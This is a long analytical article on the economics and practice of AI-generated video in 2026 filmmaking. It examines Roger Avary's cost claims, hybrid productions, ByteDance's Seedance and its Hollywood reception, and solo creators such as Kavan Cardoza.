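A filmmaker who throws away nine-tenths of the footage still has more than $428,000 left. At Zada's price, generation would use up the entire budget only if the filmmaker kept just one second in 250. At Seedance's $9, the filmmaker could throw away more than 99.8% of the footage and stay within budget.

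The right share to assume could be higher or lower. Topaz Labs reported that Massive had generated "millions of prompts" across its projects. A million 15-second clips at $5 each would cost $5 million, so many of those prompts were probably for still images or cheaper tests, but the number still suggests a lot of discarded work. By contrast, Genvid's *Emmy Award-Winning, Pixar Veteran Commercially Releases "The Seeker," An AI Generated Film* says that *The Seeker*, a science fiction film that former Pixar employee Stephan Bugaj made almost alone, took less than a tenth of the iterations that most AI short films need. Genvid had a commercial reason to present the process as efficient, because it sells the software Bugaj used, a version of which Massive has since adopted.

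The conclusion doesn't depend much on the share. At one second in ten, switching from Veo to Seedance would save $13,500, or 3% of Avary's total. Even if video generation were free, his film would cost almost as much.

The remaining $430,000 has to cover the script, voices, music, editing, sound mix, lawyers and insurance. It also has to pay people to write the prompts, choose among the results and repair them, and someone to make the 720p clips sharp enough for a cinema. If one skilled person costs $10,000 a month, which is again only an assumption, the money buys 43 months of work. That is enough to employ seven people for about six months, with almost nothing left for the cast.

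Seven people is a small team even for a film of this kind. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that about 31 people made that fully generated feature. Avary's budget would pay 31 people for about six weeks each. If any of his three films has actors on camera, the same money must also cover a stage and a crew. Zada plans to shoot his own film on a soundstage with union actors before deciding which parts to generate, so the film would cost far more than his figure of $20 a minute.

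Not everyone is charged the list price. ByteDance gives selected independent filmmakers free credits every month in return for testing new features and giving feedback. Zada said that ByteDance had quoted some major studios $2 million for special access without restrictions. That would buy more than 3,700 hours of video at the ordinary price. A small producer can therefore pay much less than a studio for the same model, though studios normally get the better deal. Prices may have changed since ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in July.

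### Reported budgets run from $2,000 to $30 million

Budgets for other AI productions are little help in judging whether $5,000 a minute is realistic. They vary widely, mostly because companies count costs differently.

*Dreams of Violets*, a drama about the massacre of protesters in Iran, is near the bottom. Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* announced that the first-time filmmakers Ash and Pooya Koosha had made the feature in two months for less than $2,000. Even if the video had cost nothing, that would leave less than $500 a month for each of them, so the figure clearly excludes normal wages. Generating a 90-minute film once at Zada's price would cost about $2,000, so the figure is believable as a bill for AI tools if the Kooshas discarded very little or found cheaper video.

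Genvid is more open about what it counted. It says *The Seeker* used less than $2,000 worth of AI credits and cost about one five-hundredth as much as equivalent animation would have on its earlier productions. That is a larger reduction than Avary's. But an experienced director made the film almost alone, and his time would be the largest item in any full budget.

The producers of *Critterz* announced a budget of under $30 million. If the film lasts 90 minutes, that is up to $333,000 a minute, or nearly 67 times Avary's rate. They planned to finish it in nine months and show it at Cannes in May 2026. Then OpenAI shut down Sora, its video tool, and Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the film had missed the festival and that its producers were aiming for early 2027. Filmmakers who depend on another company's model risk losing access to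 it, and a price per minute doesn't reflect that risk.

Avary's $5,000 falls between these extremes. It is plausible for a small team that works quickly and pays itself modestly, but much less plausible as the full cost of a film that opens in cinemas, because it leaves nothing for advertising. The comparison with $1 million holds only if the footage is equally good. Avary said his looked "kind of amazing, actually", but he has not yet shown the public a finished film.

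### Money for the word "AI"

Avary's other argument, that AI makes it easier to raise money, got more attention, perhaps because he was so frank about it. He said he had succeeded "just by attaching the word 'AI'" and because his was a technology company. He said money "gets thrown at it".

The A.V. Club's *Pulp Fiction's Roger Avary said "AI" and got funding for three movies* drew a less flattering conclusion. Venture capitalists had put more than $200 billion into AI in 2025, and some people already called the industry a bubble. If investors will fund anything labeled AI, Avary's success is evidence about investors more than about filmmaking. The article questioned how much AI the films would contain and whether he had simply found a useful marketing term. No Film School's *‘Pulp Fiction’ Co-Writer Roger Avary Announces He’s Using AI* was friendlier to him but also questioned whether such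 announcements would lead to meaningful results or were "headline cash-ins".

The objection is a good one, and Avary's own account supports it. He said that he put "AI" in front of the projects and the money came, and he did not say that investors had studied his costs.

His two arguments are also hard to reconcile. A film that costs $450,000 shouldn't need much investment. A production company gave Barker $750,000 for *Obsession* on the strength of a horror short, with no AI involved, so one might expect an Oscar winner to be able to raise $450,000. Most likely, Avary's films cost much more than $5,000 a minute, or nobody wanted to fund them as ordinary films at any price. He may also have tried to sell them only at their old, far larger budgets.

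Investors do, however, have sensible reasons to prefer a company like his. Investing in one independent film buys a share of that film's earnings, and most such films lose money. An investor in a technology company owns part of every film it makes and any tools it develops, and can sell the stake at a profit before any film comes out. Venture funds buy stakes of that kind and rarely finance individual films. So Avary may have reached a different and much richer group of investors, rather than changed the minds of those who had turned him down. ETCentric's *Staircase Studios AI Plans 30 Projects Over Next 3 to 4 Years* describes a similar case, in which the lead investor in an AI film company was Kenneth Lerer, a co-founder of the Huffington Post.

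AI can also help a director persuade cautious backers. Safai, one of Massive's founders, explained in Music AI's *Why the Future of Filmmaking Depends on the Creative 'Misuse' of AI* that he uses video models to make polished teasers for films that have not been made yet. A studio that can watch two minutes of a war epic takes less of a risk than one that has only read the script. This advantage would remain after any bubble ended, and it applies equally to films the director then shoots with cameras.

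Some of the money in AI filmmaking comes from companies that sell AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that ByteDance had privately discussed financing AI films, and that Luma, an American maker of video models, had funded a separate company that teaches filmmakers to use Luma's tools. A seller of video models can profit from a film that loses money if the film attracts customers. Avary hasn't named his investors or said how much they put in, and there is no evidence that any of them sell AI tools. But if such sellers finance a large share of AI films, the number in production will be a poor guide to how many make commercial sense.

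Low costs do not guarantee a return. If Avary can make a spectacular minute for $5,000, so can his competitors, and distributors will soon stop paying extra for spectacle. The skills are also spreading quickly. Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How*, reports that the AI video company Higgsfield now gives anyone access to the prompts behind its feature-length films. Investors who back AI films because they are cheap to make are also betting that few other people will make them.

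The fairest test would be to offer the same investors the same script at the same budget, once with AI and once without. Avary changed the kind of company, the partner and the production method all at once, but his next project offers a little evidence. In April 2026 he signed on to write and direct *Paradise Lost*, from John Milton's poem about the fall of man, for another AI-oriented company, Ex Machina Studios. The sales company K5 International would be selling the film at the Cannes market, according to Deadline's report, *Roger Avary To Direct Biblical Epic ‘Paradise Lost’ With Help Of AI*.

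Independent producers traditionally finance a film by selling it at Cannes before shooting it. Distributors in different countries promise to pay for the rights, and the producers borrow against those promises. *Heaven*, another film with AI effects from Ex Machina, was also going to seek pre-sales at Cannes, according to Film Stories' *I, Robot director Alex Proyas is making a new, ‘AI-enabled’ sci-fi film*. These distributors care mostly about whether audiences will turn up. Both films' plans to seek pre-sales suggest that "AI" alone is not enough to pay for a feature.

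Avary said *Paradise Lost* would cost "a fraction" of what *Beowulf* did, but Deadline heard that its budget would still be ambitious for an independent film, which presumably means well over $450,000. The film is to have real actors, which probably accounts for part of the difference, and its producers promise to work in line with Hollywood's unions. AI seems to have made an unaffordable film affordable, though still expensive, which would be a considerable achievement.

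A bubble might not be bad for Avary. Even if his investors lost everything, he would still have made three films he could not otherwise have made. Later directors would be worse off, because they would have to raise money from people who remembered the losses.

### No sign of the Christmas film by early December

In early December 2026, none of the three films appeared to have a public title, trailer or distributor. Avary and Massive had apparently not announced release dates more exact than the ones he mentioned to Rogan. The Christmas film was supposed to be in cinemas that month, but distributors normally start advertising a family film weeks or months ahead, so a wide release in time for Christmas looked very unlikely.

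*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first fully AI-generated film to reach cinemas. If that is right, Avary had not released a fully generated film in cinemas before then. The claim doesn't rule out an earlier hybrid film, but people would probably have noticed a cinema release by an Oscar winner who had promoted it on Rogan's podcast.

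He had also picked the same month as two big sequels, *Dune: Part Three* and *Avengers: Doomsday*, both due in December according to The A.V. Club's *Dunesday leads December’s busy holiday film season* (2026). A small film without a known distributor would have had trouble finding screens alongside them.

The faith-based film still had time, since Easter 2027 falls on 28 March. It is probably not *Paradise Lost*, which its producers also call "faith-based". Avary said in February that all three of his films with Massive were already in production, whereas *Paradise Lost* belongs to a different company and had no cast or start date in May, according to Production List's *Paradise Lost* (2026). The war epic, which stood to gain the most from cheap effects, never had a release date.

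## How other directors and producers planned to use AI video

Several other directors have described their plans in more detail than Roger Avary has. They range from one director generating part of a single battle and filming everything else to another wanting a cast with no human actors. The most useful way to compare these projects is by how much of the film a video model generates, because that largely determines who still gets hired.

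### A battlefield and an icy river

Michel Hazanavicius, the French director who won an Oscar for *The Artist*, used AI in the opening battle of *The Third Hand*, his film about a wounded soldier in the First World War. Vincent Maraval, who runs the French sales and production company Goodfellas, said in September 2026 that the battle took two days to shoot with AI and would have taken ten without it, according to The A.V. Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer*.

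Hazanavicius was not at the event, so the figures come from Maraval alone. Actors and a crew still performed some of the battle during the two days of shooting, and the model probably enlarged what they filmed. Maraval argued on financial grounds that the current market all but forces makers of period films to look to new technology, and added that AI was "more profitable" for investors. When the interviewer asked about the people who lost eight days' work, he replied that it was "the director's choice". If a hundred people would have been on set each day, which is only a guess, the production saved 800 days of wages on one scene.

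Jon Erwin has been much more specific about his use of AI in *Young Washington*, a drama about the young George Washington that opened in American cinemas on 3 July. In one scene, Washington and a companion nearly drown in a freezing river. Erwin told *Variety*, in an interview that Hiru News republished, that the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland and put the actors on a real raft among pieces of prop ice. He filmed the close-ups there and used AI tools to generate the wider shots, extending the pool into a large river. Nobody had to get into icy water, and the production could stay in Ireland.

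AI altered or generated about 100 of the film's shots, perhaps 5% to 10% of the total, since feature films often have between 1,000 and 2,000. Erwin employed five AI artists and an AI producer, who made some of the establishing shots and helped show real, rented cannons being fired. For a scene he had missed during the main shoot, Erwin filmed two employees of his company, Wonder Project, in street clothes, and the AI team turned them into British soldiers on horseback. Ordinarily he would have had to bring back costumes, horses and riders for another day.

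Erwin did not use AI for large crowds, although it could have generated them. He hired extras and duplicated them with conventional effects. Some viewers criticised the film's use of AI, and Erwin said they had mistaken ordinary effects for generated ones. D'Silva (2026), in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*, quotes a viewer who was "pretty sure" from the lighting and movement that some shots of the French were AI. Those shots may have been AI, or they may have shown extras.

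Erwin's rule is to do "everything you possibly can" for real and then use AI for "a bigger canvas". Avary's claim that AI is just visual effects fits this kind of film very well. Erwin also compares AI to the digital camera, which let him compete as a young man in Alabama when he couldn't get jobs on productions that used film. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a video model can replace what was in front of the camera, while switching from film to digital didn't reduce what had to be there.

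He has a commercial interest in AI video because he leads Innovative Dreams, an AI production company that Wonder Project founded with the video-model company Luma. But if he were only trying to sell AI, he would probably have used it for the crowds too.

Erwin used AI more extensively in *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part series for Amazon with Ben Kingsley. AI generated much of the architecture, the desert and the supernatural events, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Erwin filmed the whole series in one week on a studio lot in Culver City, where Cecil B. DeMille had hired hundreds of workers in 1926 to build a Jerusalem set. A traditional production would have needed months and several locations. The actors' performances are real, but the production didn't need most of the people who would have built sets or scouted locations.

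### Amazon's toolkit

Amazon MGM Studios, which owns that lot, has a team developing AI tools for film and television crews. Albert Cheng, a television executive, leads it. The team's main product is Project Nara, a set of production tools that runs on Amazon's cloud computers, and Erwin used it on *Young Washington*. According to The Decoder's *Amazon launches AI Studio to cut film and TV production costs*, Amazon wanted to close the gap between existing AI products and what directors need by keeping characters consistent from shot to shot and making the tools work with the software film crews already use. Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, and the animator Colin Brady were among the first to test the tools.

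Amazon also set up a fund for filmmakers who wanted to try the toolkit. Masunaga (2026) reports in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* that they had eight weeks to produce an animated short, and that Amazon ordered three animated series based on the results. One was *Punky Duck*, by Jorge Gutierrez, which imitated the look of stop-motion animation. Gutierrez withdrew shortly afterwards because of an online backlash against his use of AI. Amazon's tools have thus been used for a hundred shots of a live-action drama and for cartoons that depend on AI from the start.

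Cheng, whose job is to achieve such savings, thinks AI can cut the cost of a show to a half, or even to almost a fifth. This is a much smaller reduction than the two-hundredfold one Avary claimed, but the two figures are compatible because Avary was talking about effects, while Cheng was talking about whole shows, whose budgets also cover writers, actors and editors.

Amazon's aim, he told Masunaga, is to spend the same amount of money and make more shows. He expects this to create jobs. Crews will be smaller, but there will be more productions, each finished sooner, so "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". That depends on what he counts as a job. Somebody who works on four ten-week shows instead of one forty-week show has had four jobs and exactly the same amount of work. If Amazon's total spending doesn't change, then

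paid work = total spending × share spent on wages ÷ average wage

The number of shows doesn't appear in this equation, so making more of them on the same budget creates more paid work only if a larger share of the budget goes to wages or if people earn less. If anything, AI lowers the share spent on wages, because some of the money goes to computing. Cheng's argument would work if cheaper shows attracted so many viewers that Amazon chose to spend more in total, but he didn't describe that plan.

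His case for Los Angeles is better. AI productions can use a soundstage, he said, so "we don't need to go to London". That would matter in a county that has lost so much filming to other places. But London has soundstages too, and a model can generate the same scenery in either city. AI removes the need to travel for scenery, but tax credits are still a reason to film elsewhere. Cheng seems to recognise this, since Amazon has been talking to "a number of bodies" about extending California's production incentives to AI-assisted films.

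### Films that mix the two

Rupert Wainwright plans a more even mix for *Sebastian*, a feature about the Christian saint set in third-century Rome. He intends to shoot part of it on location in Europe and generate the rest with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald. He compared the new tools to the moment when streaming a film to a television "finally became possible". People had already been able to watch video on the internet for years, but it worked badly. Wainwright evidently thinks AI video has just become good enough to use, and ancient Rome is an obvious use for it because the city can't be filmed as it was and is very expensive to recreate with sets.

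Alex Proyas, the director of *The Crow*, has a similar reason for making *Heaven* with AI. *Alex Proyas to Direct ‘Heaven’ With AI-Driven Tools* (Ruimy, 2026) describes it as a much-delayed $100 million project that would finally get made with the new tools.

The makers of the horror film *Terrarium* have explained more about how they intend to work than those of any other hybrid. Jason Zada is writing and directing it, and Steven Schneider, who produced *Paranormal Activity*, is one of the producers. Artlist, which sells an AI production platform, is paying for the film. Giardina reports in *'Paranormal Activity' Producer Steven Schneider, Artlist and Secret Level Reveal Plans* that Artlist did not reveal the budget.

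Reports differ on how much of *Terrarium* will be made with AI. The Los Angeles Times, citing Zada, reported that it would be "entirely generated using Seedance's model". But the same story calls the film a hybrid and says that Zada will film real actors on a soundstage. *Last Week, Everything Changed* (2026), a statement published on 1 June by Zada's production company, Secret Level, quotes him calling it "a hybrid horror film" with live action shot in Los Angeles. Giardina and Artlist also describe it as a hybrid. The newspaper probably meant that Seedance would make all of the generated footage. That would be consistent with Artlist's role if its platform gives the crew access to Seedance, which it may, since such platforms often combine models from several companies.

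Zada's statement was less reliable about the schedule. He wrote that this year was about "shipping" and that "*Terrarium* is in production right now." Giardina had described it as in preproduction a few days earlier, and in July Zada announced in *Exciting News* (2026) that he was "officially in pre-production". He had evidently started casting and testing shots by June, but most directors wouldn't call that production.

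### How Zada plans to make *Terrarium*

For a project whose plot is still secret, Zada starts with a very detailed outline and characters rather than a finished script. He then writes a rough version of a scene, prompts a video model to generate it, and edits the clips together straight away.

Zada calls the results "dailies". On an ordinary film, dailies are the raw footage from the previous day's shoot, which the director watches to check whether the scene works. Fixing a problem at that stage is expensive, but Zada can find it before he hires a crew. If the door is frightening but the woman's speech about it is dull, he can cut the speech that afternoon and generate the scene again. At his price for Seedance, each version of a three-minute scene costs about $60.

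The outline becomes a script over many rounds of this. Meanwhile he casts the film, draws storyboards and tests shots, steps that normally happen one after another. Artlist's *Terrarium* says the company wants its tools to allow more experiments at this stage, "before a shoot becomes expensive".

Zada will then film the story on a soundstage with union actors, a cinematographer and a production designer. Only after the shoot will he decide which parts work better as photographed and which a model should generate. He might keep the actress's filmed face and generate the impossible corridor behind the door. He could also give the model the camera footage as a reference, so that a generated shot follows her movements. Artlist mentions using AI to extend shots, recreate missed ones and generate scenes the production could not otherwise afford.

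Zada is applying a long-standing practice from animation to live action. Animation studios make rough versions of their films from drawings and temporary voices, then rewrite and recut them repeatedly before starting the final animation, which is too expensive to throw away. Zada's rough version looks much more like a finished film than theirs do.

That could be a problem as well as an advantage. Directors and editors often get attached to temporary music and are disappointed by whatever is composed later, and the same could happen with a generated performance. An actress might arrive on set after the director has spent months watching a generated performer play her part. Rewriting in response to the dailies also favours whatever the model does well. If Seedance generates monsters well but an argument between sisters badly, the argument will probably get shorter with each draft, which would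 add to Heather Anne Campbell's complaint about averaging machines.

Zada plans to film first and choose afterwards which shots to replace with generated ones. This is cautious but not especially cheap, since he will pay actors and a crew for some shots he won't use. If a generated version fails, he can fall back on footage of real performances.

Zada has promised a workflow that follows the rules of the directors' and actors' unions. But he told Giardina that other departments would be non-union because roles were changing and "one person can play a lot of different roles". This would affect workers such as camera assistants and set decorators. Artlist nevertheless describes the film as "fully union-compliant", which is true of two unions at most.

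### Generated pictures with human voices, and a generated cast

Darren Aronofsky, who directed *Black Swan*, was already making AI video when the Cruise–Pitt clip appeared. His AI studio, Primordial Soup, makes *On This Day… 1776* with *Time* magazine, a year-long series of short videos, each about what happened on the same date in the American Revolution. In *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*, Orland (2026) describes photorealistic scenes with avatars of George Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin.

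AI generates the series' visuals, but union actors provide the voices, according to The Mary Sue, and a team led by the screenwriter Lucas Sussman writes the scripts. Editors, artists, directors and designers also work on the series, and post-production is conventional. Aronofsky is an executive producer. Ubiratã Online reports that his partners wanted to show the Revolution as "a fragile experiment" that might have failed. The Mary Sue's writer suggested that they could have spent more money and filmed it instead. That is a fair response for a feature, but a series with new episodes every week for a year would have needed a large number of extras in period costume throughout.

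Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, called the series a glimpse of "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI". The series also advertises the technology, because Primordial Soup has a partnership with Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells the video model Veo (eWEEK, *Darren Aronofsky Reimagines the Revolutionary War Through AI*, 2026).

Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, used real people's faces and voices in *Nightborne*, a 13-minute science fiction horror film he generated entirely with Seedance 2.0. The film features the likenesses of 32 people and began with the work of human concept artists. Dark Horizons' *Neill Blomkamp Releases AI Short “Nightborne”* reports that he directed it through prompts and regards it as a full test of the process before he makes a feature the same way. He has founded Barley Studios to make such films.

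Every image in these two projects appears to be AI-generated, so the relevant difference between them is how much of each performance still comes from a person.

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, wants to make *Three Guns at Dawn* without human performers on screen. He described it as a noir film about three brothers, a corrupt policeman, a drug dealer and a serial killer, "built around AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors" (The A.V. Club, *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*). He is still the writer and director, but it is unclear whether actors will provide the voices or whether he will film real streets as settings.

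Paul Schrader wrote the script, in which the brothers were Black, during the 2023 strikes and sold it to Netflix, with the director Antoine Fuqua attached as producer. At the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, Schrader said that no Black actors had wanted to appear in a film with "no good Black people" in it, and that when AI came along, "I didn't need Black actors." The filmmaker Boots Riley, whose *I Love Boosters* is about three Black women who steal luxury goods, called the claim that Black actors refuse to play criminals a lie (Giacomazzo, 2026, *‘Taxi Driver’ Writer Paul Schrader*).

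Schrader then changed his explanation. He wrote that he and Fuqua could have found Black actors, but not three "bankable" ones, meaning actors famous enough to persuade investors to pay for the film. He had later made the brothers white and still couldn't find three bankable actors. He added that "AI actors need not be bankable."

The first explanation is more troubling. When actors turn down a part, the writer learns something about the script, and a writer who can generate the cast can ignore it. The second makes little sense as a case for AI, because a film as cheap as Curry Barker's *Obsession* can cast unknown human actors too. AI helps only if it cuts other costs enough that the film doesn't need famous actors, or if investors accept the word "AI" as a substitute for a star, as Avary says his did.

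Schrader also said he was making the film because he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities", and not so much for the story, which is probably the best explanation of what he is doing. He said he had three other projects planned without AI, the first due to start shooting in October. Another of his planned films, *The Doors of Perception*, is to include 15 minutes of AI-generated drug trips, so it would use relatively little AI, like *Young Washington*. He said of the industry's workers, "Those jobs are gone, babe."

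### Who had decided before the clip appeared

The Cruise–Pitt clip cannot have persuaded the people who were already working with AI before it appeared. Amazon started its AI team in the autumn of 2025 and announced it to Reuters on 4 February 2026, about a week before Ruairí Robinson's post. According to the Reuters report carried in Interaksyon's *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), humans were to be involved in every step of the creative process. Aronofsky's first two episodes came out in the last week of January. Erwin had already used AI on his Amazon series *House of David*, and Zada launched a course in AI production for film professionals on 5 January.

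Others made their plans public later. Proyas announced *Heaven* in April. Schneider had joined Zada's film by late May, when Wainwright was meeting Seedance executives. Blomkamp's short must also have been made after Seedance 2.0's release. Schrader had been promoting AI on social media for some time, but his plan for a generated cast and Hazanavicius's battle scene became widely known only in September. Hazanavicius may have decided to use AI much earlier, since he must have shot the scene before his producer talked about it.

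None of them said that the clip had changed their minds. At least for Wainwright, Blomkamp and Zada, who all chose Seedance, having a better tool probably mattered more than the argument about it. Established directors had also become less embarrassed about AI in the meantime. Steven Spielberg said in March that he was against it "if it replaces a creative individual" but could see its value in many disciplines, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026). Hazanavicius and Erwin could both claim to avoid replacing creative individuals, but Schrader could not.

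### ByteDance goes to Cannes

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a letter accusing Seedance of "systemic infringement". In March, Osawa and Liu reported in *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* that the company had first responded to the outcry by putting the model's global launch on hold. They cited two people with direct knowledge of the decision.

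After a short delay, ByteDance launched Seedance in the United States that spring at a Santa Monica event hosted by a group with links to the Chinese government. The company advertised 100 jobs, signed up several independent filmmakers and artists, and held private talks about financing AI films. On 21 May its cloud division, Volcengine, hosted a showcase at Cannes and premiered *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film generated mainly with Seedance, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026).

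Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, attended the event at Cannes. He told Screen Daily that it was the first time he had found the characters in AI footage "charming". He had no creative role in the film and called himself an observer and a fan.

A few days later, ByteDance hosted panels about Seedance at AI on the Lot, a conference in Culver City. TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reports that Amazon MGM Studios hosted the conference. Amazon MGM provided the premises even though it belongs to the Motion Picture Association, which had demanded about three months earlier that ByteDance stop.

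The company's offer was aimed mainly at independents. It gives selected filmmakers, whom it treats as "tastemakers", free credits and early access to new features. One of them, Kavan Cardoza, makes a fantasy series alone. These filmmakers have less reason than a studio to resent Seedance. The February clips upset Disney and others because strangers were generating characters they owned, a problem that doesn't arise with a subject nobody owns, such as a third-century saint.

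Stephan Bugaj, a senior vice president at JioStar, Disney's media joint venture with India's Reliance Industries, said Seedance 2.0 had "unlocked a kind of spectacle filmmaking" that other models did not deliver quite as well. He credited its better handling of camera direction, physics, lighting and fluid action. He did not say whether JioStar uses the model.

### "Don't ask, don't tell"

Joel Kuwahara, the animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons*, said that many studios had not approved Seedance but were letting people use it "with a wink and a nod". The Decoder ran an article titled *Hollywood wants Seedance banned and reportedly also wants to keep using it*.

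Kuwahara named no studio or film, and no one else in the Los Angeles Times story confirmed his claim. It is still plausible, because a storyboard artist working from home can generate a rough version of a chase in an evening, show it to the director and delete it, so that no Seedance footage reaches the screen. The studio benefits from the preview and can truthfully say that it never approved the tool. Artlist also cites Janice Min, the head of the trade publisher Ankler Media, for the view that Hollywood uses more AI than it admits. Artlist sells a licensed alternative, so it has a commercial interest in making studios uneasy about the tools they use.

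Amit Jain, the chief executive of Luma, thinks studios might use Chinese models for early work such as developing concepts, but will not use them for finished footage because the political and legal risks are too high. He told the Los Angeles Times that Disney would never make its next *Snow White* with ByteDance's model, and that the reason was not really technical.

Jain runs Luma, which competes directly with Seedance and benefits if studios believe him. But he conceded that Seedance is popular, and his argument doesn't depend on Luma's product being better. It also fits the known projects, since the features whose makers have openly chosen Seedance, such as *Terrarium* and *Sebastian*, are independent films. The $2 million quotes that Zada described show that ByteDance hoped to sell to major studios, but not that any of them paid.

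Early work and finished footage may be harder to keep separate than Jain suggests. A generated test shot that everyone likes tends to stay in the edit, and somebody then has to remake it with an approved tool or keep quiet about where it came from. Many productions also use platforms that offer models from several companies, so a producer may not know which model made a shot unless somebody kept a record.

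A studio that wanted to be sure would have to ask its effects suppliers and freelancers directly, and according to Kuwahara, many studios would rather not ask. An American model as good as Seedance and nearly as cheap would solve the problem. Zada would switch to one immediately. "We're not loyal," he said. "Whatever is the best, we're going to use it."

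## Films made by one person, and films made by viewers

In February, Rhett Reese forecast one person at a computer making a film as good as Hollywood's. Many of the clips people shared that month suggested instead that viewers would change films to suit themselves. *Seedance will spell the end of Hollywood* (2026), a column in the University of Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, separated the two ideas. The columnist saw hope in an "Indie Renaissance", in which anyone with a terrific script could make a film without a crew, but dreaded an endless stream of video "hyper-personalized" to each viewer's desires.

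A person who makes a film alone makes it for other people to watch, while a viewer who asks for a film is also its audience, and perhaps its only one. The success of solo-made films is poor evidence that viewer-made films will succeed, because people who enjoy a stranger's series may not want to make their own. Roger Avary's three films fit neither category, since he announced them as features for general release and companies are backing him.

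### How Kavan Cardoza makes a fantasy series

Kavan Cardoza's *The Chronicles of Bone* is a dark fantasy series on YouTube. It puts Robin Hood, King Arthur, Peter Pan and other public-domain characters in a world ruled by vampires, who permanently control the mind of anyone they bite. He releases an episode every month. Episodes average 3 million views and the YouTube audience is 500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald.

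Cardoza writes the script first, according to Creative Bloq's *AI filmmaking is a gimmick if you don’t know the rules*. *How an AI film series gets sold!* (Fiumi, 2026) describes the "Temu outfit" he then puts on, a cheap version of a character's costume that he assembles from old props. For the Last Lost Boy, the only survivor of Peter Pan's gang, he photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered brown jacket. He gave the photographs to an image model and revised the results until he had a stylised character with a battered mask and a distinctive look. He then used those pictures as reference inputs for Seedance and repeated the process for the rest of the cast.

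Without the photographs, the model could easily produce a different mask in every clip. Cardoza says he now depends completely on Seedance because it keeps his characters consistent from shot to shot.

Cardoza treats locations in much the same way. He generates each one in sections, so the model has pictures of what is behind the camera as well as in front of it. He then generates and edits at the same time, finishing 30 to 40 seconds of nearly final footage before he moves on, according to Magnific's *The Chronicles Of Bone*. Jason Zada plans to work this way on the rough version of *Terrarium*, whereas Cardoza's clips make up the finished film. Cardoza corrects the colour and polishes the effects with ordinary editing software.

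"AI doesn’t replace filmmaking," Cardoza told Creative Bloq. "It replaces the physical shoot." His own career supports that claim, since he went to film school and spent years directing music videos in Los Angeles, where he lit, shot and edited them himself and built parts of the sets in his house. He became known for making a budget of $20,000 or $30,000 look three or four times bigger. His example is good evidence that a trained director can now work without a crew, but much weaker evidence that anyone can.

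Fiumi says he makes every frame and sound effect himself, but Creative Bloq describes a small team at his studio, Phantom X. He may make the episodes alone and have help with everything else.

### Why 3 million views can be enough

A YouTube view is worth far less than a cinema ticket, and many of the people behind those 3 million views probably stopped before the end. But a filmmaker with no crew doesn't need much money. Assuming YouTube pays $3 per thousand views, an episode earns $9,000. At Seedance's reported price of $9 a minute, a 15-minute episode costs $1,350 to generate if Cardoza keeps one second in ten. That leaves $7,650 for a month's work. A crew of 30 would get $255 each.

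He doesn't have to rely on advertising, either. Fiumi reports that Freepik, a Spanish company that sells access to AI image and video tools, bought the remaining introductory episodes and the first season. Freepik's Magnific brand calls itself a co-producer, and the series is a good advertisement for its products. Nobody has published the price, so it is hard to know whether the show would cover its costs without a sponsor that has tools to sell.

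Cardoza has planned five seasons, and the third chapter of the first had come out by July, according to *Creating an Epic AI Universe* (Day and Swedlow, 2026). He hopes a major studio will eventually turn the series into a film. He evidently sees working alone as a way into Hollywood at least as much as a replacement for it, though what he could sell depends partly on who owns AI-generated work.

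Other solo filmmakers have spent a lot of time on much less footage. Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs*, a science fiction short with a robot and a ruined Paris, from an idea he had kept for ten years because he couldn't film it. He needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours, or about six full working weeks, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). The film might never have existed without AI, but that much work would put off most people who just wanted something to watch.

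Hooroo Jackson, who makes whole features with generative AI, has tried giving viewers a small part in the result. One of his films lets them choose the protagonist, and *Strings*, which premiered on 28 February 2026, has a randomised ending. He puts the total budget at $4,500. These films are still made by one person, because Jackson made all the versions in advance and the viewer only picks one or gets one at random.

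### Changing a story that already exists

The most familiar kind of viewer-made film alters something the viewer has already seen, as the new endings to *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things* that circulated in February did. The Observer's columnist imagined fans of the hospital drama *The Pitt* generating episodes in which their favourite couples got together, and "right-wing cultural warriors" replacing Lupita Nyong'o with Sydney Sweeney in *The Odyssey*. The second example suggests that people may want to recast a film for reasons that have little to do with its story.

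Enthusiasts were more interested in how few limits the tool had. The newsletter AI For Humans said Seedance 2.0 had "no IP restrictions at all", meaning it would generate characters the studios owned. It added that there might never be restrictions because the model came from China. It expected huge consequences for Hollywood and online video makers. Its prediction was about access to famous characters and did not describe viewers making whole films for themselves.

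Celebrity deepfakes and famous characters had made Seedance 2.0 well known. By 16 February ByteDance was already promising to block both, after Disney and Paramount Skydance had sent it legal demands, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). That spring ByteDance gave more people access by adding the model to its video-editing app CapCut for paying users in several parts of the world, including Southeast Asia and Latin America, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes.

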